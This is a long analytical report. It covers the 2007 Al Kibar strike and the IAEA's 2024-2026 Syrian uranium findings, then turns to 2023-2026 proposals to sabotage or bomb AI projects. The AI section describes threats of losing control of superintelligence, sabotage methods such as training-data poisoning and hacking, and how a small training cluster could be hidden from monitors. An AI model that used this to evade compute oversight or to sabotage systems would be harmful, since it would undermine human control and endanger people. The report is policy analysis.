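A further problem is that expected retaliation can lead a government to claim a strike, rather than result from the claim. A government that plans a small raid and hopes to avoid a war has a reason to keep quiet, but one that expects a war anyway gains little from silence and may need to explain itself to its own voters and allies. In June 2025, Israel's leaders were preparing for Iranian missiles before they made any public statement. Syria and Iran were also very different opponents, since Iran had a large missile force and no civil war, and could do much more damage than Assad could after 2011.

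The useful comparisons are therefore between small attacks. Israel claimed the strikes on Osirak in 1981 and Ain es Saheb in 2003, and many of its raids in Syria from 2018 on, and none of them led Iraq or Syria to attack Israel. The unclaimed strike on T-4 led to rocket fire. These cases suggest that retaliation usually depends more on the size of the attack, the number of dead and the victim's situation than on whether the attacker admits responsibility. The argument among Syria's leaders after Suleiman's death is better evidence for the value of silence, because doubt about the attacker's identity was a factor in their decision.

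The effect of the strikes on inspections depended on what the IAEA knew beforehand. In Syria it had no access to the reactor and no knowledge of the fuel, so it lost a chance to find proof. In Iran it had been tracking a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium and could no longer account for it. Leaving the June 2025 strikes unclaimed would hardly have changed that, since Iran had already cut back inspections after the unclaimed killing of Fakhrizadeh.

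## What inspectors found after Assad fell, 2024 to 2026

The IAEA's inquiry in Syria, stalled since 2011, began to move again in 2024, while Assad was still in power. Grossi met him in Damascus that March. Before the government fell in December, inspectors took samples at the three sites that the agency had linked to the reactor and had first asked to visit in May 2008. NTI's *Marj as-Sultan Uranium Conversion Facility* lists the names that news reports gave the sites: Marj as-Sultan (15 kilometres east of Damascus), Masyaf and Iskandariyah.

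Assad's reasons for letting the inspectors in are unknown. Satellite images had shown landscaping at these places in 2008, and he may have thought that nothing incriminating remained. But environmental sampling can detect traces that a clean-up misses. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for single uranium particles too small to see and measure their isotopes.

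In September 2025 Grossi told the Board of Governors that samples from one of the three places contained many particles of natural uranium "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that people had processed it. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that he also said some of the particles were consistent with the conversion of ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Mills extract this concentrate, also called yellowcake, from ore. To make metal fuel, a plant converts it into an oxide, then a fluoride, and finally metal. The particles therefore suggest that Syria was carrying out an early step in making reactor fuel itself.

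Some accounts, including *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), place these traces at the reactor site, but Grossi told the Board they were found at one of the related places. That location makes them more informative, because Syria had blamed Israeli missiles for the uranium found at Dair Alzour in 2008, and Israel had not bombed the other places in 2007.

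By the time of this report, Syria had a new government. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reported that the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, had promised Grossi unrestricted access in June 2025, in an agreement covering four locations. His officials said they had no information that explained the uranium. According to the IAEA, Grossi hoped for "a good outcome in the next few months". That outcome took a year, and the largest discovery was at a place not on the agency's list.

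### Site 99

On 10 August 2026, Axios' *Scoop*, citing unnamed American and Israeli officials, reported months of secret threats and diplomacy over a facility the officials called Site 99. Two Israeli officials said Assad's government had stored nuclear material from the reactor project there. Shortly after Assad fell, Israel bombed the entrances to keep people out.

American and Israeli officials then spent more than a year discussing what to do about the material. Israel told Washington that it would not accept the material staying at the site. By the Israeli account, Israel also threatened to bomb the site again if Syria did not remove the material or tried to reach it. An American official said the Israelis were concerned but had never been about to attack. Both accounts can be true, since a government can threaten a strike it has no immediate plan to carry out. The American denial is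 somewhat credible, because a narrowly averted strike would have made the American mediation look more impressive.

When the Americans raised the matter in Damascus, Syrian officials said they had not known there was nuclear material at the site. This is believable because Suleiman had guarded the project tightly, and an American official told Axios that very few people in any of the three countries knew about the store.

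In the summer of 2026, Israelis watching the site saw movements in the area and suspected that Syria was breaking its understandings with Washington and trying to get at the material, perhaps with Turkish help. The Trump administration asked Israel not to act and brought in the IAEA, which reached an agreement with Syria about three weeks before the article appeared. That timing fits Syria's 17 July letter to the agency, which disclosed an undeclared site and invited inspectors to verify "any nuclear material to be potentially found" there, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

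Ynet notes that the IAEA has not identified the site in the letter as Site 99, but it probably was. The dates agree, and Grossi said that his inspectors had to "tear down walls" and go through narrow passages to reach the uranium. That would fit a site with bombed entrances, but it would also fit a well-hidden store, so it proves little by itself. The main discrepancy is that an American official told Axios that the material included yellowcake, while inspectors found uranium metal. The official may have used the word loosely.

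In a joint statement with Grossi on 18 August, the Syrian foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, said that Syria had "acted on its own initiative" in making the disclosure (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026). He could say this more easily because Israel had made its threats in private. The logic resembles Olmert's in 2007, except that Israel was now keeping quiet about a threat instead of an attack, and its silence made it easier for Syria to comply. The effect of this silence seems limited, however, since Syria went ahead even though Axios had published the threats eight days before the joint statement.

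Al-Sharaa also had much less to lose than Assad, who had ordered the reactor. Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the new government was eager to settle the nuclear and chemical weapons issues it had inherited. The success of quiet pressure in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that Bush's July 2007 plan to give Assad an ultimatum would have worked.

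### The August inspections and the report of 1 September

Grossi visited Syria on 17 and 18 August. At Dair Alzour he saw Syrian teams excavating the reactor site. He also visited the undeclared store outside Damascus. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that he went to a separate location that held large quantities of graphite. Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, had denied in 2009 that inspectors had found any graphite at the reactor site. Inspectors went to two more locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, though Zappei reported that they were still waiting for sample results. On 29 August they returned to Dair Alzour to check on the digging.

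The IAEA sent its findings to member states on 1 September.

| Place | What the IAEA reported |
|---|---|
| Dair Alzour | A gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor under construction, with cooling structures "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor" |
| A related location | Conversion of uranium, fuel fabrication, or both |
| A related location | Temporary storage of construction material |
| A related location | Temporary storage of construction material on its way to or from the reactor, and planned reprocessing |
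| The newly declared store | About 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste |

The agency concluded that Assad's government should have declared the reactor, the fuel fabrication plant and the fuel store. Its evidence on the reactor was stronger than the cautious phrase about the cooling structures suggests. The cooling structures alone would only have weakened Syria's old claim that its river pumps served a civilian water plant. Together with tonnes of fuel for this type of reactor, they leave no serious alternative to the conclusion that Syria was building one. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) still described the finding as "very likely", the 2011 wording, but the 2026 list of undeclared facilities includes the "nuclear reactor under construction" without that qualification.

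### How the fuel compares with Yongbyon's core

The core of the Yongbyon reactor holds 50 tonnes of natural uranium metal in about 8,000 rods, or 6.25 kg a rod. If the Syrian rods weighed the same, 55 tonnes would be about 8,800 of them. The Syrian core was probably slightly larger, with 843 fuel channels on the IAEA's 2011 estimate against the 812 that Albright gave for Yongbyon. If each channel held the same weight of fuel, a full Syrian core would have needed

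50 tonnes × 843 ÷ 812 ≈ 52 tonnes

Syria therefore had enough fuel for one complete core, with about 3 tonnes to spare. These figures are rounded, and the surplus could easily be one or two tonnes larger or smaller.

The match leaves little doubt about the purpose of the rods. Syria's only declared reactor runs on a small core of highly enriched uranium and could not have used them. The other 18 tonnes, a quarter of the total, are scrap of the kind left over from casting and machining rods, which supports the finding that Syria made the fuel itself.

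The find also fills a gap in the case the United States made in 2008, when it did not explain where Syria would get its fuel. Grossi said on 7 September 2026 that the reactor had been "almost completed". Yadlin recalled that his analysts in Israeli military intelligence had expected it to start within about two months.

It is less certain whether the fuel was ready in time, because the IAEA's report, as Al Majalla notes, does not establish when Syria made the rods. Most of them probably date from before the raid, since a government would have little reason to make fuel for a reactor it no longer had. But American officials said in 2008 that they had information that North Korean help continued after the bombing, and Syria could have kept making rods if it hoped to build another reactor.

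One core would have been enough for a first bomb, since the reactor could have run on it for the roughly 15 months needed to make a significant quantity of plutonium. Syria would still have needed to separate the plutonium. It had probably not got far with this, since the agency described the reprocessing only as "planned", at a location that also served as a builders' store. Grossi called the reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, but warned that the intentions of Assad's government "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*).

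### What the 2007 strike left behind

Israel destroyed the reactor in 2007 but not the fuel, the graphite or the fuel plant. Yadlin told the broadcaster Al Sharq in August 2026 that the planners had focused on the reactor's main building because any uranium in Syria would lose its value once the reactor was gone. This explanation may partly be hindsight. The Americans, who shared intelligence with Israel, could not say in 2008 where the fuel was, so the planners may not have known where to strike it.

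Yadlin was right in a narrow sense, because natural uranium can't be used in a bomb as it is, and as far as anyone knows Assad never built another reactor or an enrichment plant. The reactor was also the part of the programme that took longest to build and would have been hardest to hide a second time. But Syria still had fuel, graphite and some trained people, so it could have started again. It is hard to say how far the bombing deterred Assad from doing so, and how far the civil war that broke out in 2011 prevented him.

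The uranium stayed outside safeguards for almost 19 years after the raid, and Syria was at war for much of that time. The store held more than seven times the IAEA's significant quantity for natural uranium, which is 10 tonnes. In January 2013, Hibbs (2013) wrote in *Assad's Uranium Inventory* that he and several journalists had been told Israel and Western governments feared that 50 tonnes of uranium hidden in Syria might be on its way to Iran. The reporters suspected Marj as-Sultan, where a large orchard had been disappearing for no obvious reason. Hibbs was unimpressed, because as far as he knew nobody looking for the uranium had ever seen any.

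His informants were close on the amount of fuel and right that it was near Damascus. They may not have seen it, though, because anyone who assumed that Syria had copied Yongbyon would have arrived at about 50 tonnes. Governments had suspected for at least 13 years that the fuel existed, but inspectors could not look until the government in Damascus changed.

After 2024, Israel still acted as if the material had value. It bombed the entrances to Site 99, and its officials said it was prepared to do so again. An American official told Axios that the material could be used in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive matter. Natural uranium would be a poor choice for one because it is only weakly radioactive. The more serious worry was probably that another state with a reactor or an enrichment plant might obtain it.

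### The Board closes the case

On 9 September 2026 the Board adopted a resolution, submitted by Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, ending its 2011 finding of noncompliance. No state objected, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past* reports that delegates applauded. The Board had been divided in 2011, but by 2026 Russia and China no longer had an allied government to protect, and the agency could base its conclusions on fuel its inspectors had checked instead of on satellite images.

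The Board ended Syria's non-compliance case because Syria had supplied the accounting reports and design information that Assad's government had withheld. It took the subject off its agenda, encouraged Syria to continue digging at Dair Alzour and asked Grossi to report further results, according to QNA's *IAEA Board Ends Syria's "Non-Compliance" Case*. Britain's representative told the Board that there was "a wider story to be told", asked for updates on the material's origin and urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

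Iran blamed Israel for the long delay. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026) claims that one of the IAEA's deputy heads acknowledged at a briefing on 2 September that past attacks had impeded access to the Syrian locations. Iran has an obvious interest in this argument after the bombing of its own plants, but the IAEA itself complained in 2008 that the 2007 strike had hampered its work. The bombing of Site 99 in 2024 may also have made the store physically harder to reach. The attacks explain much less of the delay at the three related locations, which Israel did not bomb in 2007.

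The Board's decision did not settle what will happen to the uranium. American officials told Axios they expected it to leave the site before the end of 2026. Al-Shaibani said it would remain in Syrian custody and suggested that Syria might use it in a peaceful nuclear programme. Grossi said the choice was Syria's, and that the agency only needed to know where the material was "until the last gram", according to Associated Press' *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons*. His inspectors had installed cameras where the uranium was stored.

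*Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, an opinion article in The Algemeiner, argues that a state that keeps nuclear fuel without a reactor will raise doubts about its intentions, and that new Syrian nuclear capabilities could provoke more Israeli strikes. The dispute over Site 99 could easily resume if Israel demanded that the material leave Syria altogether, but the cameras may be enough if Israel only wanted it moved out of a bombed tunnel and monitored.

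### Where the uranium came from, and what Iran knew

The IAEA has established that Syria made the fuel, but it has not said where the uranium came from. It may have come from Syria's own phosphate. In the 1980s the agency helped Syria set up a pilot plant near Homs to extract yellowcake from phosphoric acid, and the particles reported in 2025 show that someone in Syria was converting yellowcake. But a pilot plant is small and would have had to run for a long time to supply 73 tonnes. North Korea could have sent yellowcake or metal along with the reactor design. Pierre Razoux, a French analyst, told AFP (2026) that the material most likely belonged to the Al Kibar programme, but that Syria might also hold material Iraq had got rid of in the early 2000s.

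North Korea's part may stay unclear for some time. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi said he was not currently tasked with investigating it. They also quote the Institute for Science and International Security, which complained that the IAEA's findings do not "fill in the missing information" about reprocessing or cooperation with Pyongyang.

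The evidence about Iran is weaker still. In June 2008 an adviser to Israel's National Security Council told the *Guardian* that Iran was involved and was to receive a share of the plutonium. The Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman later wrote that Iran had financed the reactor, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed over whether Iran knew what its money was paying for. In August 2026 a former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre told Al Sharq that Syrian scientists had talked of funding channels linked to Iran.

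Most of the claims about Iran's role come from Israelis, and the Syrian source was repeating what colleagues had told him. The project's managers had divided the work so that nobody at his level could see the whole project. The Bush administration did not name Iran as a partner when it made its case in April 2008, and neither the IAEA nor the American government has since established that Syria, North Korea and Iran had a three-way agreement. Iran may plausibly have helped fund the reactor, given how closely it worked with the Syrian government, but the only evidence of a plan to share plutonium is a single unconfirmed claim.

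The programme's technical records could settle some of these questions, but according to Al Majalla nobody has recovered them. It is also unclear who took charge of the uranium after Suleiman's death in 2008, or whether anyone moved it during the war. Othman, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission throughout, might know, but he left Syria after Assad fell.

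## Proposals to stop AI projects by sabotage or bombing, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that governments should be ready to destroy or disable a dangerous AI project before its developers finish it, much as Israel destroyed Assad's reactor. They worry about artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, which nobody has built yet. Their proposals range from an announced policy of airstrikes to sabotage that the victim might mistake for a software fault.

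### Why some writers want force available

The most drastic argument is about losing control of AI. Developers train a modern AI model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can reliably give a model particular goals this way, and that a superintelligence with the wrong ones could kill everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that chance to an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

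If they are right, it matters little which country builds the system, and a government cannot protect its citizens just by stopping its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause would gain perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide halt, which would need a way to deal with any government that refuses to take part.

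Other writers worry at least as much about a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else. A government that expected this might prefer a war now to certain defeat later.

Both groups want to act early, for a reason similar to the one behind Israel's deadline in 2007. Bombing Al Kibar after the reactor had started operating could have contaminated the Euphrates. Once developers have trained a model, they can copy its weights like any other file, so destroying the data centre may no longer destroy the model. Until then, the project depends on a large number of chips that fill buildings and use a lot of electricity, which an attacker could target.

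### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI developers to pause for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME magazine that this was far too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Governments would track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of these chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

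He wanted governments to say explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. His policy depends on other governments knowing about it beforehand, but he did not discuss whether the attacker should claim responsibility for a particular strike.

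Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his proposal might cause. The headline simplifies his position, since he proposed accepting a risk of war but did not want one. The objection still applies, because the case for a strike depends heavily on how likely the AI danger is.

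Readers argued about this in an online discussion of the article. One put the risk from AI at about 1 per cent and opposed the plan. Another answered that 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million. That figure is the expected number of deaths from AI, and a strike would save that many only if it removed the whole risk and caused no harm. Suppose instead that a strike halved the risk, which would save 40 million expected lives. If it also raised the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people by four percentage points, the gain would disappear:

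0.005 × 8 billion = 0.04 × 1 billion = 40 million

If the risk from AI were 50 per cent, halving it would save two billion lives in expectation, and the same strike would look easy to justify. People who disagree about the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed may therefore disagree only about how dangerous AI is, and not about when war is justified.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed the case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which again calls for an international agreement backed by the threat of force. Scher and colleagues start from the book's central claim and draft such an agreement.

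### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal came from people closer to the American government and the technology industry. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

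"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes a ladder of increasingly violent steps that a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state starts by spying on the project. It can then sabotage it covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with the training data or by hacking the system so the finished model performs badly. The paper's example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges in about 2010 and that the United States and Israel reportedly created. If covert sabotage is not enough, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling. The next step is to strike the building itself, which could be followed by wider conflict.

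They write that, for deterrence to work, each side's readiness to sabotage the other "must be common knowledge". But they also see an advantage in covert attacks, which can bring "minimal diplomatic fallout".

The paper's question-and-answer section denies that the paper advocates attacks and presents MAIM as a description of what states would do anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the response of a supporter quoted by the Center for AI Safety, who said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

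Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, raised the same ambiguity in an article mainly about whether MAIM would work. A commenter writing as one of the paper's authors conceded that it could have been clearer. He explained that states can already cripple each other's large AI projects, a factual claim, and that they should keep things that way, a recommendation. They might do so by agreeing to disclose how much compute they have or not to bury their data centres.

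### The critics and the replies

The same month, the think tank RAND published the first detailed criticism, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr repeated its main points in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watched the other almost to the point of paranoia.

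Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side knew it could still hit back after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first successfully.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared the two kinds of deterrence point by point. The table lists their main doubts beside the commenter's replies.

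| What deterrence needs | Nuclear weapons | AI projects, according to the critics | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch | Progress comes in small steps | Thousands of AIs doing AI research without people would be a clear one |
| Warning | Defenders see missiles coming | Developers could hide or disperse a project | States can watch today's large data centres, but may need agreements later |
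| A known attacker | Usually obvious | AI could help attackers disguise themselves | This confuses attacks by AI with attacks on AI, and a military strike is attributable |
| An attack that works | Almost certain | Developers could rebuild or move | Uncertainty does make MAIM less stable than MAD |

The red line matters most for the comparison with Al Kibar, where the finished cooling pipeline was the last visible step before startup. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics in AI Frontiers, draws a similar line at fully automated AI research, which it treats as the most plausible route to AI dominance. The commenter expected this stage to take months, which would leave time for sabotage. It is a sensible place to draw a line, but outsiders might struggle to tell whether a data centre is running automated researchers or serving ordinary customers.

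The two sides also seem to be counting different targets. Mazarr's hundreds of sites would matter to an attacker trying to cripple a country's whole AI industry, while Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind one leading project, which might depend on a few buildings. But even a small attack could be very dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which might deter China from carrying out its own threat.

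*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would depend on threats to fire missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security would thus first remove the covert steps on MAIM's escalation ladder, leaving those an attacker would find hardest to deny.

RAND researchers have proposed alternatives to strikes. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise publicly not to attack each other's AI projects, and to make their own projects harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, without restricting the pace of AI progress. These plans address the danger of war between rivals, but do much less about Yudkowsky's fear that any superintelligence, whoever builds it, could kill everyone.

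### A draft agreement with enforcement terms

MIRI's researchers have tried to combine the threat of sabotage with rules. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a "Threat of Sabotage" regime as one possible future and considers how to make it more stable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* links that idea to Yudkowsky's proposed airstrikes and points out that both depend on somebody being able to detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence.

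Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Each H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them running without a break would reach the banned level in

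10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 63 million seconds

or about two years. A government that wanted to cheat faster would need a bigger hidden cluster. But the draft's authors also estimate that better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to a third each year. After three years of such progress, the 16 chips could match the same model in less than a month. For this reason the draft also bans research that makes AI training more efficient.

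A state suspected of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal demand, whereas the IAEA waited 52 days to see Dair Alzour. But the coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each demand by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites.

Article XII, "Protective Actions", covers the use of force. If there is credible evidence that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, a member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military action. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The Council reviews each attack only afterwards, and since it decides by consensus, an American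 or Chinese attacker could probably veto criticism of itself.

Olmert kept silent about the strike, but the draft requires a public statement with each attack, at once or "as soon as security permits". The attacker must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and assets it targeted, and promise to stop once stated conditions are met. Other members agree not to retaliate against a measured attack or treat it as a provocation.

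These terms could make a victim less likely to misjudge how far an attacker intends to go. Olmert reportedly sent Assad a similar reassurance through Erdogan, but in private. The promise not to retaliate has limited value because it binds only members, and the most likely target is a government that stayed outside the agreement. The legal basis is also doubtful because the draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which Israel invoked unsuccessfully after bombing Osirak.

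### Known threats and unclaimed attacks

A threat can deter only people who know about it. If developers blame a sabotaged training run on a programming error, the sabotage delays their project but gives their government no reason to abandon it. Mutual assured AI malfunction therefore needs publicity to deter, but its more covert methods work best when the victim suspects nothing.

A government can reduce this conflict by announcing a general policy and staying silent about particular attacks. Israel had done both by 2007, with the Begin Doctrine and Olmert's silence. But a well-known policy makes each attack harder to deny, because observers will suspect the government that announced it. A leader who publicly draws a red line also risks what Fearon calls audience costs if he doesn't enforce it. Fearon has since contributed to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*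 (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND on how such a race might cause instability.

A government can also threaten privately. By the Israeli account, Israel did this over Site 99 in 2026, and Syria opened the site to inspectors. A private threat requires knowing where the project is and whom to warn, so to discourage clandestine AI projects it has not found, a government must announce beforehand what it would attack. Once it finds one, it can still choose between a private warning, an unclaimed attack and a public one. Members of MIRI's proposed coalition would have less choice, because the agreement would eventually require them to explain even computer sabotage.

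Public argument also matters because most people regard training AI as legitimate business. Wildeford and Delaney note that launching missiles at data centres is "beyond the pale", and that MAIM could hold only if governments came to see large AI projects as something like acts of war. An unclaimed attack would do little to change opinions of AI projects, just as Israel set no legal precedent by staying silent in 2007.

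### The missing precedent and the lack of a government policy

Al Kibar is an obvious precedent for these writers to cite, since Israel destroyed a hidden project just before it became dangerous and no war followed. Yet neither Yudkowsky's TIME article nor the deterrence chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions it. Scher and colleagues leave it out of their precedents for force, which include Stuxnet, the 2025 attacks on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. Stuxnet fits the rules in their draft badly, because neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility or published the explanation those rules would require.

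As of December 2026, no government is known to have adopted a policy of sabotaging or bombing foreign AI projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist. Mazarr, in an essay that refers to events of early 2026, wrote that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking as MAIM predicts. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual competition with no moment of defeat approaching. This evidence concerns public positions, and plans for covert sabotage would probably stay secret. Iran's 2026 threat against American AI data centres in the Gulf was a threat of retaliation, not an attempt to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

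## Whether a strike on a hidden AI project could be passed over in silence

No state is publicly known to have bombed a secret AI project. In 2026, Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf, and bombs destroyed a university computing centre in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform. These sites were not hidden, so the attacks are imperfect tests, but they show how attackers, owners and customers behave when computing facilities are attacked.

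The quiet after the raid on Al Kibar had at least seven ingredients, which can serve as conditions for a future strike.

| Condition | At Al Kibar |
|---|---|
| The owner wants to hide the project | Syria had broken its safeguards agreement |
| The site is remote and few people die | A building near the Euphrates, with ten or more dead whom Syria never admitted |
| One building holds what matters | The reactor, though the fuel was elsewhere |
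| The attacker can keep quiet | Israel had a military censor and Bush's promise of silence |
| A private channel carries assurances | Erdogan, by some accounts |
| The target is weaker | Syria would probably have lost a war |
| Other governments prefer not to know | Only North Korea condemned the raid at the time |

Nobody knows which of these mattered most to Assad, so a strike that met only four or five of them might still pass quietly.

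### What the owner would gain by protesting

Assad's reason for playing down the raid was unusually strong, because a debate about it would have exposed his breach of the safeguards agreement.

No treaty forbids a government to train a powerful AI model or obliges it to declare the chips it uses. A government whose secret AI project was struck could tell the truth about the building and still look like the victim of an illegal attack. Its position would be closer to Iraq's in 1981 than to Syria's in 2007. Iraq had declared Osirak, so it lost nothing by complaining, and the Security Council condemned Israel within two weeks.

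Iran also protested loudly after the strike on Sharif University of Technology, its leading science university, in the early hours of 6 April 2026. The data centre there supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), which cites the Iranian agency Fars. The university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, spoke openly about the AI work. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning* quotes him as saying that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology" and that the university had spent two years training models in Persian. In an open letter from Sharif University of Technology (2026), he asked universities abroad to condemn the attack publicly.

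A government with a hidden project might have more to protect than Iran did. It might have bought its chips in breach of American export controls, and publicity could expose its suppliers. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened those controls, further restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The government might also have a second site to protect, or not want its citizens to know how easily foreign aircraft got through.

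These motives are real but weaker than Assad's. Export controls are American law, and a government that sees them as an attempt to hold it back loses little by admitting that it evaded them. In the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". Those officials would take the bombing of a data centre as proof that they were right.

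A treaty would change this. Under the agreement MIRI's researchers have drafted, a member with a hidden cluster would be breaking its word, so it would have much the same reason for silence as Assad had, while a government that never joined would have no violation to hide. But the draft also obliges the attacker to explain each attack in public.

### How small a hidden cluster could be

Al Kibar was hard to recognise partly because it had no large power supply, but a data centre needs one. If finished as planned, Stargate UAE, a complex in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, will draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear power reactor. Power lines, substations and cooling plant on that scale are easy to see in satellite images, and the owners usually announce these data centres anyway. An attacker could find such a site without spies, but could not expect its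 destruction to go unnoticed.

A much smaller cluster could still do serious work. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Chips rarely run at full speed during training, so assume that 5,000 Nvidia H100s reach 40 per cent of their peak of 989 trillion operations a second. They would repeat that training run in

2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (5,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 10 million seconds

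or just under four months. At the 2025 price that MIRI's researchers used for their draft, the chips would cost about $160 million. With cooling and the rest of the equipment, the cluster might draw 7 megawatts. That is little more than a quarter of the heat expected from Al Kibar, and the racks would fit in a hall about the size of a basketball court.

An owner could hide a 7-megawatt AI project in a factory, hospital or university that already uses a lot of electricity. Many of these buildings are in cities, so a project small enough to hide need not be remote. An owner who feared bombing would also have a reason to put it among civilians.

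Few governments would risk a war to stop somebody from reproducing a 2023 model, but training a model of the same ability takes less computation every year. Suppose that a huge site needed 10²⁷ operations to train the first really dangerous model. The 5,000 chips can perform about 6 × 10²⁵ in a year, or 6% of that. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, as MIRI's researchers estimate, then after about two and a half years the chips could train an equally capable model in a year. Small hidden clusters would therefore become worth attacking soon after the large ones did.

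The chips need not be in the project owner's country. The American restrictions of November also cover data centres abroad where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bombing a rented cluster would mean attacking a third country, and probably a company that did not know what its customer was training. That country would have no reason to keep the strike secret.

### What a bomb would leave behind

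After the 2007 raid Syria still had tonnes of fuel, but it was useless without a reactor. An attacker who destroyed a data centre after training had finished might leave behind the more dangerous part. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a one-gigabit connection, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits a second = 8,000 seconds

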